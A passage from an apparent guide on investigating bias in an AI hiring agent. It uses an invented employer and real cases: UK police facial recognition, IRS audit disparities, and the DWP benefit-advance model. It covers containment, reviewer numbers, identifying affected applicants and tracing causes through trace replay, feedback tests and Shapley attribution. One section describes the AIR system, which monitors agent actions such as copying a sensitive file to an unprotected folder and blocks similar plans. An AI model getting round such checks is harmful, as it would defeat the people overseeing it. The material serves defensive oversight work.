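The employer should also test any fallback rule on past applications and compare the results across groups before using it. For example, "Advance everyone with the required licence and two years' unbroken experience" sounds neutral but penalises applicants who have taken career breaks.

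Under the hypothetical employer's grading rules, month 6 counts as a critical incident, so the owner has one hour to act. The owner could reasonably put all proposed rejections on hold and freeze the agent's memory immediately. Recruiters could then make the decisions while engineers test the launch version. Restoring the launch rate right after the month-4 alarm would have spared 500 people in group B a rejection.

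### What to preserve first

Putting rejections on hold and stopping new entries to memory erase nothing, so the team can do both immediately. Before anyone edits an instruction, clears a memory or installs an old version, engineers should copy the following, starting with whatever is likely to disappear soonest:

1. The agent's memory and the profiles it retrieves, which can change with every case.
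2. Traces, which logging software may delete automatically after a set time.
3. Instructions, settings and tool permissions, including those of the second agent that summarises CVs.
4. Version numbers for the model, tools and retrieval software. If a supplier runs the model, the employer should ask it to keep that version available, because a version number is little use once the model has gone.
5. Monthly figures, group labels and recruiters' decisions, including every proposal they changed.

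Engineers should then load the copy into a separate system and run some cases through it several times to check that it behaves like the live agent. The copy contains applicants' personal data, so the employer should limit who can open it and decide when to delete it.

The team should also record when each containment measure took effect. The month-7 selection rates will include decisions by recruiters as well as the agent, and an analyst who does not separate the two could credit the agent with an improvement that the recruiters made.

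### What software can contain by itself

The incident-response system *AIR* automates containment for individual actions. For each rule, a developer specifies the tool that triggers it, a plain-language description of the incident, and the remedy. For example, whenever an agent runs code, a rule might check whether the agent has copied a sensitive file into an unprotected folder. If so, the agent deletes the copy, abandons the task, and then writes a new rule to block similar plans in future.

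In tests on GPT-5 agents that wrote code, handled objects in a simulated environment or used a web browser, AIR detected more than 90% of incidents in each setting, and its repair and prevention rates were above 95%. Checking took 7 to 12 seconds on average, and repair took 10 to 26. On safe tasks, the checks made agents 40 to 44% slower. They raised no false alarms in 85 such tasks, although the browser agent completed only eight of its 35 tasks.

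Only one of the 25 coding task categories concerned bias. AIR detected 22 of 30 incidents of "code with bias issues" and prevented 17 from recurring, the lowest prevention rate of any coding category. The researchers did not test whether AIR could detect an agent treating groups of people differently, a pattern that checks on single actions can miss.

AIR could still help enforce a limit that people have chosen, such as "no rejection without a reviewer's name", but it relies on the agent to judge whether a rule applies. For a limit this simple, a permission setting in the recruitment software would be more reliable.

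### How many reviewers the employer needs

In month 6 the agent rejects 4,200 applicants from group A and 3,160 from group B, or 7,360 in all. At six minutes each, reviewing these rejections takes 736 hours. If a full-time reviewer works 160 hours a month, the employer needs 4.6 reviewers, with no allowance for breaks, meetings or difficult cases.

If it assigned only two, either the backlog would grow by 4,160 applications a month or the reading time would fall to 2.6 minutes per application. The shorter reading time would be easy to overlook, because the records would still show that a person had approved every rejection.

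Reviewers must also choose the right decisions to reverse. To bring group B back to its launch rate, they would have to advance 280 of its 3,160 rejected applicants, or 8.9%. If they also reversed 8.9% of group A's rejections, group A's selection rate would rise to 36.2%, and group B's rate would be only 0.77 times group A's. Telling reviewers to be more lenient with everyone would therefore leave most of the gap.

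### When people follow a biased recommendation

In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) tested whether people correct a biased hiring tool. They analysed 1,526 decisions by 528 US adults recruited online. For each decision, participants had four minutes to read a job description and five CVs and choose three candidates to interview. Two candidates were white men, and two were men from one other group (Black, Asian or Hispanic). A separate group of raters judged these four to be about equally well qualified. The fifth candidate was unqualified, and the researchers excluded decisions that selected him.

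Anyone who avoided the unqualified candidate had to choose two people from one group and one from the other. Participants first chose without advice. They then saw simulated AI recommendations that were balanced, moderately biased or completely one-sided. To set the moderate bias, the researchers measured how often three real language models favoured white candidates when ranking CVs. These are the results for high-status jobs, such as construction manager and nurse practitioner:

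| Recommendations | How often they favoured white candidates | Estimated chance that a participant chose two white candidates |
|---|---|---|
| None | Not applicable | 49% |
| Balanced | 50% | 49% |
| Moderate bias towards white candidates | 74% | 75% |
| Moderate bias towards the other group | 26% | 25% |
| White candidates only | 100% | 90% |
| Other group only | 0% | 9% |

When the tool was moderately biased, participants reproduced its preferences almost exactly. A low opinion of the tool did not reliably protect them. When the tool recommended only the other group for high-status jobs, even participants who thought its advice was poor favoured white candidates 44.6% less often. Hiring experience made no clear difference either, though that analysis was exploratory.

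Before choosing, some participants took an implicit association test, a timed sorting task that measures how readily someone links, for example, a race with high status. Taking the test appeared to make participants select about 13% more candidates who went against the stereotype, but none of the individual comparisons was statistically significant. Employers should not rely on such a test as their main safeguard.

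People probably followed the recommendations more readily in the experiment than they would with many real applications. The four CVs were so similar that participants had little besides the recommendation to guide their choice. They also had only about a minute per qualified candidate, and their choices did not affect real applicants.

Professionals in a European study followed the advice much less closely, but it still affected their choices. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. First, 528 members of the public in Italy and Germany did timed arithmetic and played a game that tested whether they would repay money. The researchers used the results to train models to predict performance. The "generic" models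 considered gender and nationality, and the "fair" models did not.

Then 1,411 human-resources and banking professionals each chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs, and earned more if the people they chose had performed well. They worked either alone, with the fair AI, or with the generic AI. The researchers told those using the generic AI that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

The warning did not make people less likely to follow the generic AI than the fair one. Without AI, the professionals tended to favour women and Germans. The fair AI removed the gender bias but not the nationality bias. The generic AI, which favoured men and Germans, shifted choices against women and Italians.

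Yet even when the AI strongly preferred one applicant, the professionals chose that person only about 55% of the time. They had more information than Wilson and colleagues' participants, since the applicants differed in age, education, income and interview score. Their own preferences also influenced their choices, with or without AI. Low compliance therefore does not prove that reviewers are carefully correcting bias, because they may reject fair advice as well as biased advice.

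### Making human review more independent

These results suggest hiding the agent's recommendation until the recruiter has recorded a decision. In the US experiment, people without advice chose the two groups at similar rates. But neither study tested a delayed recommendation, and the European professionals were biased even without AI. The invented employer would need to check whether independent review narrows its gap.

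If reviewers receive only the applications the agent recommends rejecting, they know its recommendation even if it is removed from the screen. To hide it, the employer would have to mix in applications from the 2,640 applicants the agent recommends advancing, which would raise the work to 1,000 hours a month, or about 6.3 full-time reviewers. Reviewers should read the original CVs, because the second agent's summaries may have the same bias. If they see the recommendation after deciding and change their minds, the employer should record both decisions.

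Reviewers also need to know when to override an AI. In follow-up interviews and workshops with 13 of the European professionals, participants asked for clearer guidance on this and said they would put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) recommends clear rules for overriding AI, continued monitoring of the results, and giving decision-makers data about their own performance and possible biases.

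For the invented employer, that could mean a short list of job requirements, a written reason for each rejection and a weekly comparison of reviewers' decisions by group. To help find out whether the reviewers are biased, the employer could also run a matched-set test, giving each copy to a different reviewer. Feng, McDonald and Zhang warn that approvers can lose interest and become a "rubber stamp", so these checks should continue as long as people do the work.

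### A stricter police setting that lasted a month

UK police tried a different kind of limit, a stricter setting on facial recognition software, but soon abandoned it. The software compares a picture of a suspect with about 19 million custody photographs in the Police National Database. Although it is a search tool and takes no action itself, the police faced a similar choice between reducing bias and keeping the system productive.

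Wilding and Boffey's *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* is based on documents from the National Police Chiefs' Council. In September 2024, police chiefs learned from a government-commissioned review that their facial recognition software suggested more wrong matches for women, Black people and people aged 40 or under. The council ordered a higher confidence threshold, so a photograph had to resemble the suspect more closely for the software to return it. The higher threshold greatly reduced the bias, but it also cut the share of searches that produced possible matches from 56% to 14%. Police forces complained that they were getting fewer leads, and the order was reversed the next month.

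The Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of later tests confirms that the software can be biased but does not mention the change in threshold, so the 56% and 14% figures depend on the reporters' account of the council's documents. The Home Office says forces run about 25,000 searches a month. At that volume, the stricter setting would reduce the number of searches that return possible matches from about 14,000 to 3,500 a month.

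Those figures do not measure how much useful evidence the police lost, because possible matches include innocent people. A better comparison would weigh the correct matches lost against the wrong ones avoided. The false-positive rate varied widely by race, at 5.5% for Black people, 4.0% for Asian people and 0.04% for white people, according to Quinn in *ICO Demands “Urgent Clarity” on Police Facial Recognition Bias*.

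The Home Office relies on people to catch these errors. A trained operator and then an investigating officer must examine each possible match, and officers must look for other evidence before acting. This did not protect Alvi Choudhury, a software engineer from Southampton, whom police arrested after officers had compared the images themselves. Wilding and Booth's *Facial recognition error prompts police to arrest Asian man for burglary* reports that police held him for nearly ten hours over a burglary in a city he had never visited. Thames Valley Police later told him that the arrest "may have been the result of bias within facial recognition technology", according to Liberty Investigates' *The rise of facial recognition policing*.

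Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026) reports that, in November 2026, police inspectors found some investigators did not know that a facial recognition match was only a lead and needed further enquiries. In a small number of cases, officers relied too heavily on the results and took inappropriate action. The inspectors also found that the software was still more likely to wrongly flag people from ethnic minorities, 26 months after police chiefs first learned of the bias. The Home Office had bought a replacement that showed no significant difference between groups in testing, and had planned operational trials for early 2026.

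Essex Police paused all use of its live facial recognition cameras after a study found that they were significantly more likely to identify Black people than people from other groups (Wilding and Booth, *Essex police pauses facial recognition camera use after study finds racial bias*). The UK data regulator, the ICO, confirms the pause in *Why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use* (2026).

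The hypothetical employer should expect similar pressure once managers complain about unfilled vacancies. Before launch, it should decide who may relax a limit and what evidence that person needs, and budget for reviewers to keep working if the repair takes longer than planned. A manager who is short of candidates should be able to ask for more reviewers, but not to restore the agent's power to reject applicants.

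## Working out who was affected and how much

The invented agent has decided 60,000 applications by the end of month 6, when recruiters take over the rejections. The employer now needs a look-back, a review of past decisions to find the people a fault affected. The look-back can start before anyone knows the cause, although finding the cause may later change its findings.

1. Fix the period. It should begin before the damage shows in the figures and end when containment took effect. The alarm sounds in month 4, but group B's selection rate starts falling in month 2.
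2. List the decisions and everything that relied on them. A rejection may also have left a note in the agent's memory that counted against the same person's next application. Someone rejected in months 3 and 5 appears twice, so analysts should count people as well as decisions.
3. Choose a comparison, meaning the treatment people should have received.
4. Estimate how many favourable decisions the group lost and what those losses cost people.
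5. Identify the individuals who need a new decision.

### How the comparison decides the number

The number of advances that group B lost in a month is 4,000 × (comparison rate − actual rate).

| Month | B applicants advanced | Lost, compared with the launch rate (28%) | Lost, compared with group A's rate (30%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,120 | 0 | 80 |
| 2 | 1,080 | 40 | 120 |
| 3 | 1,020 | 100 | 180 |
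| 4 | 960 | 160 | 240 |
| 5 | 900 | 220 | 300 |
| 6 | 840 | 280 | 360 |
| Total | 5,920 | 800 | 1,280 |

Comparing group B's current rate with its launch rate measures the loss from the decline. This comparison is defensible if the employer could justify the two-point gap at launch, for instance because fewer B applicants held a licence the job requires, and if the applicants have stayed much the same. Group A's rate is the better baseline if nobody ever justified that gap, or if good evidence shows that the groups are equally qualified. Using it counts the whole gap as harm, which overstates the loss if part of the gap has a legitimate explanation.

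An employer could arrive at a small estimate of the harm by choosing a lenient comparison. Keeping group B at four-fifths of group A's rate would have taken just 180 more advances over the six months, but the four-fifths rule is only a warning threshold. The employer should choose a comparison, and record its reasons, before anyone calculates the totals.

The choice matters even more if the applicants have changed. In the earlier example, the agent always penalised career breaks, and the share of B applicants who had them grew. Compared with the launch version, nobody lost anything. But if career breaks don't predict how well people do the job, the agent treated applicants who had them unfairly from the first day, and the loss is 1,280.

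Both totals are also uncertain. The 95% range for the loss of 800 is about 440 to 1,160, because the launch rate comes from one month's 4,000 applicants. The range for the 1,280 is narrower, about 1,110 to 1,450, because Group A's rate comes from 36,000 decisions.

### The US tax audits

The choice of comparison was central to *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits* (Elzayn, Smith and colleagues, 2024), a study of the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax authority. The study examined about 148 million tax returns and 780,000 audits, mainly for 2014. Because the IRS does not record race, the researchers estimated each taxpayer's probable race from their first name, surname and immediate neighbourhood, and calculated upper and lower limits for the gap in audit rates. They then matched some of the returns to self-reported race, which supported the assumptions behind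 those limits.

The IRS audited 0.54% of taxpayers overall, but its audit rate for Black taxpayers was 0.81 to 1.34 percentage points higher than for everyone else. Black taxpayers were therefore 2.9 to 4.7 times as likely to be audited.

Among people who claimed the Earned Income Tax Credit (EITC), a benefit for low-paid workers, Black taxpayers were 2.9 to 4.4 times as likely as others to face an audit. They made 21% of the claims and received 43% of the audits, according to Nonprofit Quarterly's *Looking for Tax Money in All the Wrong Places*. Earlier writers had suggested that Black taxpayers were audited more because they claim the EITC more often and the IRS audits EITC claimants more than most people, but this does not fully explain the disparity.

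The researchers needed to know what people owed to judge whether the gap reflected real differences in unpaid tax. The IRS normally learns this only about people it chooses to audit, so they used nearly 72,000 audits of randomly selected taxpayers. *Algorithmic Fairness and Vertical Equity* (2022) used random audits for the same reason, and found that underreporting grew more common as income rose, although the IRS audited the lowest earners as often as the highest. Elzayn and colleagues found that among EITC claimants who had underreported similar amounts, Black claimants were still audited more often.

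The researchers then simulated different ways of choosing whom to audit. The simulation selected Black claimants more often than other claimants when the goal was to find overclaimed credits, and less often when the goal was to find the most unpaid tax of any kind. The main IRS programme for EITC claimants was designed to find overclaimed credits.

The largest underpayments came from people, disproportionately non-Black, who hid so much business income that they appeared to qualify for the EITC. Only part of what they owed was an overclaimed credit, so a search for overclaimed credits ranked them too low. Black claimants' returns appeared more likely to break the rules on claiming children, and those errors do show up as overclaimed credits.

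Much of the disparity therefore came from a policy choice about what to look for. The prediction model probably added to it, because the gap was larger than differences in overclaiming would explain. The evidence about the model is tentative because the researchers could not publish details of the IRS's confidential selection process. In their simulations, audits that pursued all unpaid tax found more of it, but each audit cost more because business income is harder to check.

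In September 2023, then IRS commissioner Daniel Werfel told the chair of the Senate Finance Committee that the agency would substantially cut postal audits focused on the EITC and some other credits, and was changing how it chose EITC returns to audit. Cutting audits reduces the number of people harmed, but unless the selection rule also changes, Black claimants would still be about three or four times as likely as other claimants to be audited.

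### Finding the individuals

The invented agent rejected 18,080 B applicants over the six months. Even if the loss of 800 is exactly right, it is only 4.4% of those rejections, and it doesn't identify which ones. It is also a net figure. If the agent rejected 1,000 people whom the launch version would have advanced, and advanced 200 whom the launch version would have rejected, the loss would still be 800, but 1,000 people would have a grievance.

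The employer has three main ways to look behind the total. The times below assume six minutes per application.

| Method | What it can show | Time | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rerun past applications on the launch version and on the version that decided | How each person's chance of advancing changed | Mostly computing time | Misses any fault that both versions share |
| Have people review 1,000 random rejections from each group | How often the agent was wrong in each group | 200 hours | Identifies only people in the sample |
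| Have people review all 43,280 rejections | A new judgement for everyone | 4,328 hours, or 27 full-time reviewers for a month | Cost, delay and the reviewers' own bias |

Because results can vary between identical runs, engineers should run each application many times through both versions of the agent, with the memory and retrieved profiles as they stood on the day of the decision. If the launch version advances someone in 14 of 20 runs and the later version in 5, that person's chance of advancing has fallen from about 70% to about 25%. The rerun measures only this lost chance, since the launch version might also have rejected them.

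The sample should cover both groups, because an employer that reviewed only group B would mistake the agent's ordinary errors for bias. Suppose reviewers would have advanced 10% of the sampled B applicants and 6% of the sampled A applicants, all of whom the agent rejected. That would mean the agent wrongly rejected about 1,810 people in group B (95% range roughly 1,470 to 2,140). At group A's error rate, there would have been about 1,080, so bias may account for the other 720 or so (range 300 to 1,150). All 1,810 people deserve a new decision whatever the reason for the error, but the sample identifies only about 100 of them.

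A sensible compromise is to review a sample first, then every case of the type where errors cluster. In the career-break example, 5,760 of the rejected applicants in group B have a break, and reading their applications would take 576 hours. Reviewers should also read the applications of rejected group A applicants with breaks, since the same rule may have harmed them.

### Severity, small groups and people who never applied

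If one in ten of the applicants who advance is hired, 800 lost advances mean about 80 lost jobs. For each affected person, the review should record what they lost and whether the employer can still provide it. Applicants for vacancies that are still open should come first, because they can have a new decision this week. An interview will not restore the income lost by someone who has since accepted worse-paid work.

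A group's average can hide which of its members were harmed. If half of group B's applicants in month 6 were women, and the agent advanced 28% of the men and 14% of the women, the group's rate would be 21%. The men's rate would be unchanged since launch, but the women's would be less than half of group A's. Analysts should therefore check combinations of characteristics, such as race and sex, even though each combination contains fewer people.

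Statistical tests may be inconclusive for very small groups. If the agent advances 8 of 40 applicants from a third group, when a 30% rate would give 12, a result at least that low would occur by chance about one time in nine. But reviewers can read all 32 rejected applications in just over three hours, so they don't need a statistical estimate.

People who gave up before applying are harder to find because they left no decision to review. Elzayn and colleagues note that audits can discourage people from using benefits for which they qualify. In the hiring case, group B's applications hold steady at 4,000 a month, which is mildly reassuring, although new applicants from a recruitment drive could have replaced people who stopped applying. The employer could look for a rise in abandoned applications from group B, or for earlier applicants who no longer return. It cannot identify everyone it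 deterred, so an open invitation to apply again may be the only way to reach the rest.

### What affected people know

Applicants can report things that no record contains, such as why they took a career break, whether a recruiter asked them for extra documents, or whether a rejection made them stop looking for that kind of work. Their accounts can also prompt an inquiry when the public has no data. In 2021 the campaign group Foxglove and the Greater Manchester Coalition of Disabled People began investigating a UK benefit-fraud algorithm because it appeared to target disabled claimants unfairly. Foxglove's *We forced the DWP to explain its benefits fraud algorithm* recounts that it took three years before the groups could describe even the basic operation of the algorithm, which gave each claimant a risk score and passed cases to staff.

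The hypothetical employer could interview a few dozen rejected applicants from both groups before it finalizes its list of harms. People who agree to an interview may not be typical, so their answers are better for discovering kinds of harm than for estimating how common each kind is.

### The UK benefit-advance model

The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), which Foxglove investigated, found disparities in one of its fraud models and kept using it. New claimants of Universal Credit, the main UK benefit for people on low incomes, can ask for a repayable advance while they wait for their first payment. The model flags requests that look likely to be fraudulent, and a DWP employee decides whether to pay.

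An internal analysis by the UK Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) in February 2024 found statistically significant disparities by age, disability, marital status and nationality, according to Computer Weekly's *DWP ‘fairness analysis’ reveals bias in AI fraud detection system*. Public Law Project's *DWP needs to assess bias in its automated systems says committee* reports that a committee of MPs concluded that the department "has not yet done enough to understand the impact of machine learning", and that it then agreed to publish its analysis.

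The published assessment, DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025), covers April 2024 to March 2025. It compares groups by how often the model referred them to staff and how often those referrals were correct, meaning that staff then refused the advance.

| Group | Compared with | Relative likelihood of referral | Relative likelihood that a referral was correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 16–24 | Aged 35–44 | 1.67 | 1.21 |
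| Aged 25–34 | Aged 35–44 | 1.13 | 1.22 |
| Aged 45–54 | Aged 35–44 | 1.35 | 0.86 |
| Aged 55–65 | Aged 35–44 | 2.80 | 0.58 |
| Aged 66 and over | Aged 35–44 | 49.24 | 0.23 |
| Non-UK nationals | UK nationals | 2.27 | 0.97 |

The department accepts a higher referral rate if the referrals are also correct more often, as they were for the two youngest groups. By that standard, the model worked poorly for people over 44 and for non-UK nationals. The figure of 49.24 should be treated with caution because people aged 66 and over made up only 0.1% of the data.

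The department compared each group with the largest one because this makes the estimates more robust. If the comparison group were people aged 16 to 24, the referral figure for those aged 55 to 65 would fall from 2.80 to 1.68. The department's test also understates the burden on honest claimants. Referrals of non-UK nationals were about as accurate as those of UK nationals, but their requests were 2.27 times as likely to be referred. A non-UK national was therefore at least 2.27 times as likely to have a request referred and then approved. The NAO's *DWP begins to make headway tackling benefit fraud and error*, from the UK's public spending watchdog, notes that people in over-referred groups were more likely to have to find and supply extra evidence.

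DWP concluded that there were "minimal concerns of discrimination" and that continuing was reasonable. It gave these reasons:

- A person makes every decision without seeing the risk score or knowing that the model made the referral. Some low-risk requests go to staff as well, to guard against bias in their judgements.
- Requests that the model flagged and staff then approved took a median of one day longer to pay than requests that no fraud control had flagged. Other fraud controls caused the same delay.
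- The model was 2.9 times as effective at finding fraud as a random sample, and demanding evidence from everybody would burden far more people.
- The department would retrain the model and repeat the analysis.

The delay figure is weaker evidence than it looks because it is a median, which doesn't show how long the slowest cases took, and because it excludes anyone whose honest request staff refused.

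Critics doubt that the benefits justify the disparities. *What is the cost of DWP's UC anti-fraud algorithm?* (Trendall, 2026) reports that the model directly saved less than £5 million in three years, by identifying about 7,000 requests that staff then rejected. Caroline Selman of the Public Law Project, a legal charity, said this "raises questions about the proportionality of that tool". The department's permanent secretary disclosed the savings in a letter to MPs and also told them that the department's controls as a whole had prevented much more fraud, but that does not show how much this model contributes. The department did not say whether the savings had covered the model's cost when asked, and replied that the model was three times better at identifying fraud risk.

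Amnesty International objected instead that the department may have built systems that are "untestable for discrimination". The 2025 assessment covered only one legally protected characteristic, age. Too few of the people flagged had answered the optional equality questions to meet the department's 70% threshold, so it could not check race, sex or any combination of characteristics. The lack of a measured racial gap is therefore not evidence that the model treats racial groups alike.

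The Independent Monitoring Authority (IMA), which protects EU citizens' rights in the UK, took no further action. The IMA's *DWP’s fraud investigations, risk reviews and suspensions of Universal Credit* (2026) explains that classified information from the department helped assure the IMA that nationality was not a risk factor in the model. That does not rule out a disparity, since the IRS's audit selection produced a racial disparity without using race.

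The department sent MPs an assessment of the model's effectiveness in July 2026, according to the Public Accounts Committee's *Letter from the Permanent Secretary at the Department for Work and Pensions* (2026). In October an MP asked how many claims AI had referred for investigation, and for the referral and outcome rates by protected characteristic. In UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026), the minister replied that the department does not use AI to refer claims directly for fraud investigation, and gave no rates. The department is now testing another model, which picks existing Universal Credit claims for review, according to IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026).

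### When to update an impact assessment

A formal impact assessment is a written account of whom a system could harm and how the organisation will limit that harm. It goes out of date as the system and the people it handles change. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation requires organisations to review a data protection impact assessment at least when the risk changes. Article 27 of the EU's AI Act requires public bodies and certain private users of high-risk systems, such as lenders that score credit, to assess the effect on people's rights before first use and update the assessment when any part is out of date.

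DWP retrains its model if performance drops significantly or a fairness assessment finds disparities, according to the model's transparency record, also titled *Universal Credit Advances Model*.

For the invented employer, the alarm in month 4 is reason enough to update the assessment. A new model, a new tool, a different kind of vacancy or a marked change in who applies should also trigger an update. After the look-back, the assessment should give both totals with their ranges, the comparison the employer chose and why, and any groups it could not measure. If the employer keeps the agent in limited use, the assessment should also state who approved this and when the approval expires.

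## Tracing the cause

While recruiters handle rejections at the invented employer, engineers can look for the reason group B's selection rate fell. A simple first step is to compare the monthly rates with a dated list of everything that changed, such as model updates, edits to the instructions, faults in the data systems and recruitment campaigns. Compiling the list takes work if engineers keep this information in private notes, as Leest and colleagues found with alert rules.

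Group B's rate falls a little each month from month 2. A new model or a rewritten instruction would more likely cause a sudden drop, so the pattern suggests either something that builds up, such as the agent's memory, or a gradual change in who applies. The dates alone are not enough to tell which.

### Candidate causes and their tests

| Candidate cause | How it could widen the gap | Test that separates it |
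|---|---|---|
| Applicant mix | More B applicants have career breaks | Run the launch version on month-6 applications |
| Outcome label | "Did well in the post" means a manager's rating, and managers underrate group B | At the same agent score, compare the groups on a second measure, such as a work sample |
| Model version | The supplier updates the model | Run the same cases on both models, with everything else fixed |
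| Instructions | Someone adds a preference for unbroken experience | Restore the old text, then put the edits back one at a time |
| Memory | Recruiters' prejudiced remarks accumulate | Swap in the launch memory |
| Retrieved documents | Nearly all the profiles of successful staff describe group A | Swap in a balanced set of profiles, leaving memory alone |
| Tools | A CV reader drops qualifications from certain colleges | Give the agent correct tool output by hand |
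| Exchanges between agents | The summarising agent's wording sways the deciding agent | Run each agent alone, then both together |
| Human overrides | Recruiters reverse more of group A's rejections than group B's | Compare the agent's proposals with the final decisions, by group |

Running nine separate tests raises the risk of a false positive, just as repeating tests each month does, so the team should confirm its main suspected cause on new cases.

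### Trace replay

In trace replay, engineers use the traces of past cases to run them again while changing one component. To test memory, they could proceed like this:

1. Draw a random sample of applications from both groups, including people the agent advanced.
2. Run them on the copy of the month-6 system with nothing changed. If the selection rates differ clearly from the live ones, the copy is missing something.
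3. Run them again, still unchanged. The difference between the two runs shows the noise floor.
4. Replace the month-6 memory with the launch memory and run the same cases.
5. Check whether the selection rates moved by clearly more than the noise floor.

Tools should return the responses stored in the traces, because a live lookup might give a different answer. Sometimes the altered agent will request information that the original did not. The trace then contains no response, so someone must supply one or set the case aside.

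Suppose engineers run 500 group B applications once with each memory and get selection rates of 21% and 27%. The standard error of that six-point difference could be as large as 2.7 points, so the difference is barely distinguishable from chance. Running 2,000 applications once with each memory would halve the error whatever its source, while running the same 500 applications four times would halve it only if all of it came from variation between runs. Adding applications is therefore more useful when the question is about a group, and repeating runs is more useful when it is about one person.

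Removing memory also shortens the text the model reads, which might change decisions by itself. To rule out a similar effect of length, Morla and colleagues used their longer prompt that did not ask for reasoning. Engineers could likewise replace the suspect memories with neutral notes of the same length.

Morla and colleagues also define a different replay, which measures how much disparity enters through one component. Engineers change only the sign of group membership that reaches component c and hold everything else fixed:

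Δ_c = E[δ(a_g, a_g₀)]

a_g is the agent's action when the sign indicates group g, a_g₀ is its action for a reference group, δ records whether the decision flipped or how far the score moved, and E is the average over cases. For example, engineers could change the name on the CV that the summarising agent reads but not the name that the deciding agent sees. Any change beyond the noise floor must then have come through the summary. The researchers did not calculate this measure for separate components, so its practical value is unproven.

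If the agent's memory contributes to the bias, engineers can narrow the search by removing half the entries at a time. Ten rounds would find a single harmful entry among 1,000. If hundreds of similar remarks each have a small effect, removing either half will close only part of the gap, so it is more useful to remove entries by type, such as recruiters' comments or the agent's own notes.

### Testing for a feedback loop

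Swapping the memory can show that memory matters, but not whether the agent's own decisions helped to fill it. Wager, Chamandy and colleagues (2013), in *Feedback Detection for Live Predictors*, define feedback by comparison with a system that never acted:

feedback = ŷₜ₊₁[ŷₜ] − ŷₜ₊₁[∅]

The first term is the system's next prediction after it has published its current one, ŷₜ. The second is what the next prediction would have been if the system had never published any. Nobody can observe both for the same case, but random assignment can reveal the average difference. The invented employer could set up such a test before launch:

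1. Make two copies of the agent. The main copy stores notes and new profiles as usual, and the other keeps its launch memory and profiles.
2. Send a random 10% of applications from each group to the copy that stores nothing new.
3. Compare the two copies' selection rates by group each month.

Both copies receive the same mix of applicants, so if the gap grows only in the main copy, something it has stored is responsible. In month 6 the copy with the launch memory would advance about 27% of its 400 B applicants, while the main copy would advance 21% of its 3,600. The standard error of the difference is about 2.3 points, so the comparison could detect a six-point effect but not a two-point effect in an earlier month. A third copy that stores recruiters' remarks but not the results of the agent's own decisions would distinguish a feedback loop from prejudice introduced by recruiters.

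This design misses feedback loops that involve people's behavior. If rejected B applicants tell their friends not to apply, the applicant pool changes in the same way for both copies. The employer could instead assign whole locations at random, so that word of mouth in one city has little effect on applications in another.

An employer that made no such arrangement can partly rebuild the history. Engineers start two copies of the agent from the launch memory, give each copy the applications from months 1 to 6 in order, and let only one copy store anything. This exposes no applicant to a biased decision. The reconstruction is approximate because the records of who did well as an employee still come from the original decisions.

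Wager and colleagues developed another method because other software may depend on a predictor, which makes it hard to switch off. They add a little random noise to each published prediction and check whether it affects the next one. In the simplest version, a regression estimates β, the fraction of a nudge that comes back:

standard error of β ≈ (standard deviation of the next predictions) ÷ (standard deviation of the noise × √n)

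With 4,000 cases, predictions that vary by 20 points and added noise of 2 points, the standard error is 0.16. The test would reliably detect only strong feedback, where roughly half of each nudge returned. Adding more noise makes the test more sensitive but disturbs more decisions. The method also needs repeated predictions about the same thing, such as a web page, so in hiring it works only for people who apply more than once.

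### Sharing a change between two causes

Suppose the invented team finds that only the applicant mix and the memory matter. It runs all four combinations on group B, while group A's rate stays at 30% in each:

| | Launch memory | Month-6 memory |
|---|---|---|
| Launch applicants | 28% | 24% |
| Month-6 applicants | 27% | 21% |

The new mix alone lowers the rate by 1 point and the accumulated memory alone lowers it by 4, but together they lower it by 7. The extra 2 points appear only when both are present. This could happen if the memory contained remarks against career breaks and more applicants now had taken one.

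How much each cause seems to contribute depends on which the team changes first. The Shapley method, which comes from game theory, averages over every possible order:

| Order of changes | Effect of the mix | Effect of memory |
|---|---|---|
| Mix, then memory | 28 − 27 = 1 point | 27 − 21 = 6 points |
| Memory, then mix | 24 − 21 = 3 points | 28 − 24 = 4 points |
| Average (Shapley share) | 2 points | 5 points |

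For n possible causes, let v(T) be the total change when only the causes in set T have changed. The share of cause j is:

φ_j = Σ [|T|! × (n − |T| − 1)! ÷ n!] × [v(T ∪ {j}) − v(T)]

The sum covers every set T that leaves out j, and |T| is the number of causes in T. The shares add up to the whole change, and a cause that makes no difference in any combination gets a share of zero. A share can be negative if one change partly offset the others.

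*Why did the distribution change?* (Budhathoki, Janzing and colleagues, 2021) uses this method to explain why data have changed. It starts with a causal graph, a diagram of which variables directly affect which others, and treats each variable's dependence on its direct causes as a mechanism that can change separately. *Why did the Model Fail?* (Zhang, Singh and colleagues, 2022) applies the same idea to a change in a model's performance.

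Ordinary records cover only the situations before and after, not combinations that mix parts of the two. Zhang and colleagues estimate those combinations by giving more weight to old cases that resemble the new ones, which works only if the old data contain every kind of new case. Engineers who have a working copy of an agent can run the missing combinations directly.

The number of combinations doubles with each candidate cause, from four for two causes to 512 for nine, so it makes sense to rule out most candidates first. *Multiply-Robust Causal Change Attribution* (2024) describes an alternative that changes the causes in one fixed order. It needs far fewer estimates, but it does not account for how the effect of one change depends on which others have already happened.

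### What the shares do not prove

Memory's share is 5 points, but restoring the launch memory would raise group B's current rate by 6 points, from 21% to 27%. The Shapley method splits the causes' joint effect evenly between them, while fixing either cause removes the whole joint effect. A cause's share is therefore a poor predictor of how much repairing it will help.

The shares also explain only the fall since launch. The two-point gap that already existed needs its own explanation.

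The result depends on the causal graph being right. Zhang and colleagues describe two systems, one where X causes Y and one where Y causes X, in which the same model loses the same amount of performance. The correct explanation is a change in X in one system and a change in Y in the other, and observational data generally cannot show which system is the real one. In the hiring case, the applicant mix may have altered the agent's memory. If an increase in applicants with career breaks led recruiters to write more notes about breaks, part of the share attributed to memory came from the change in the mix.

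The launch and month-6 applicants are different people, so chance differences between the two groups affect the estimate of the mix's share. The true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.2 to 3.8 points. Memory's share is more certain because each comparison uses the same applicants twice.

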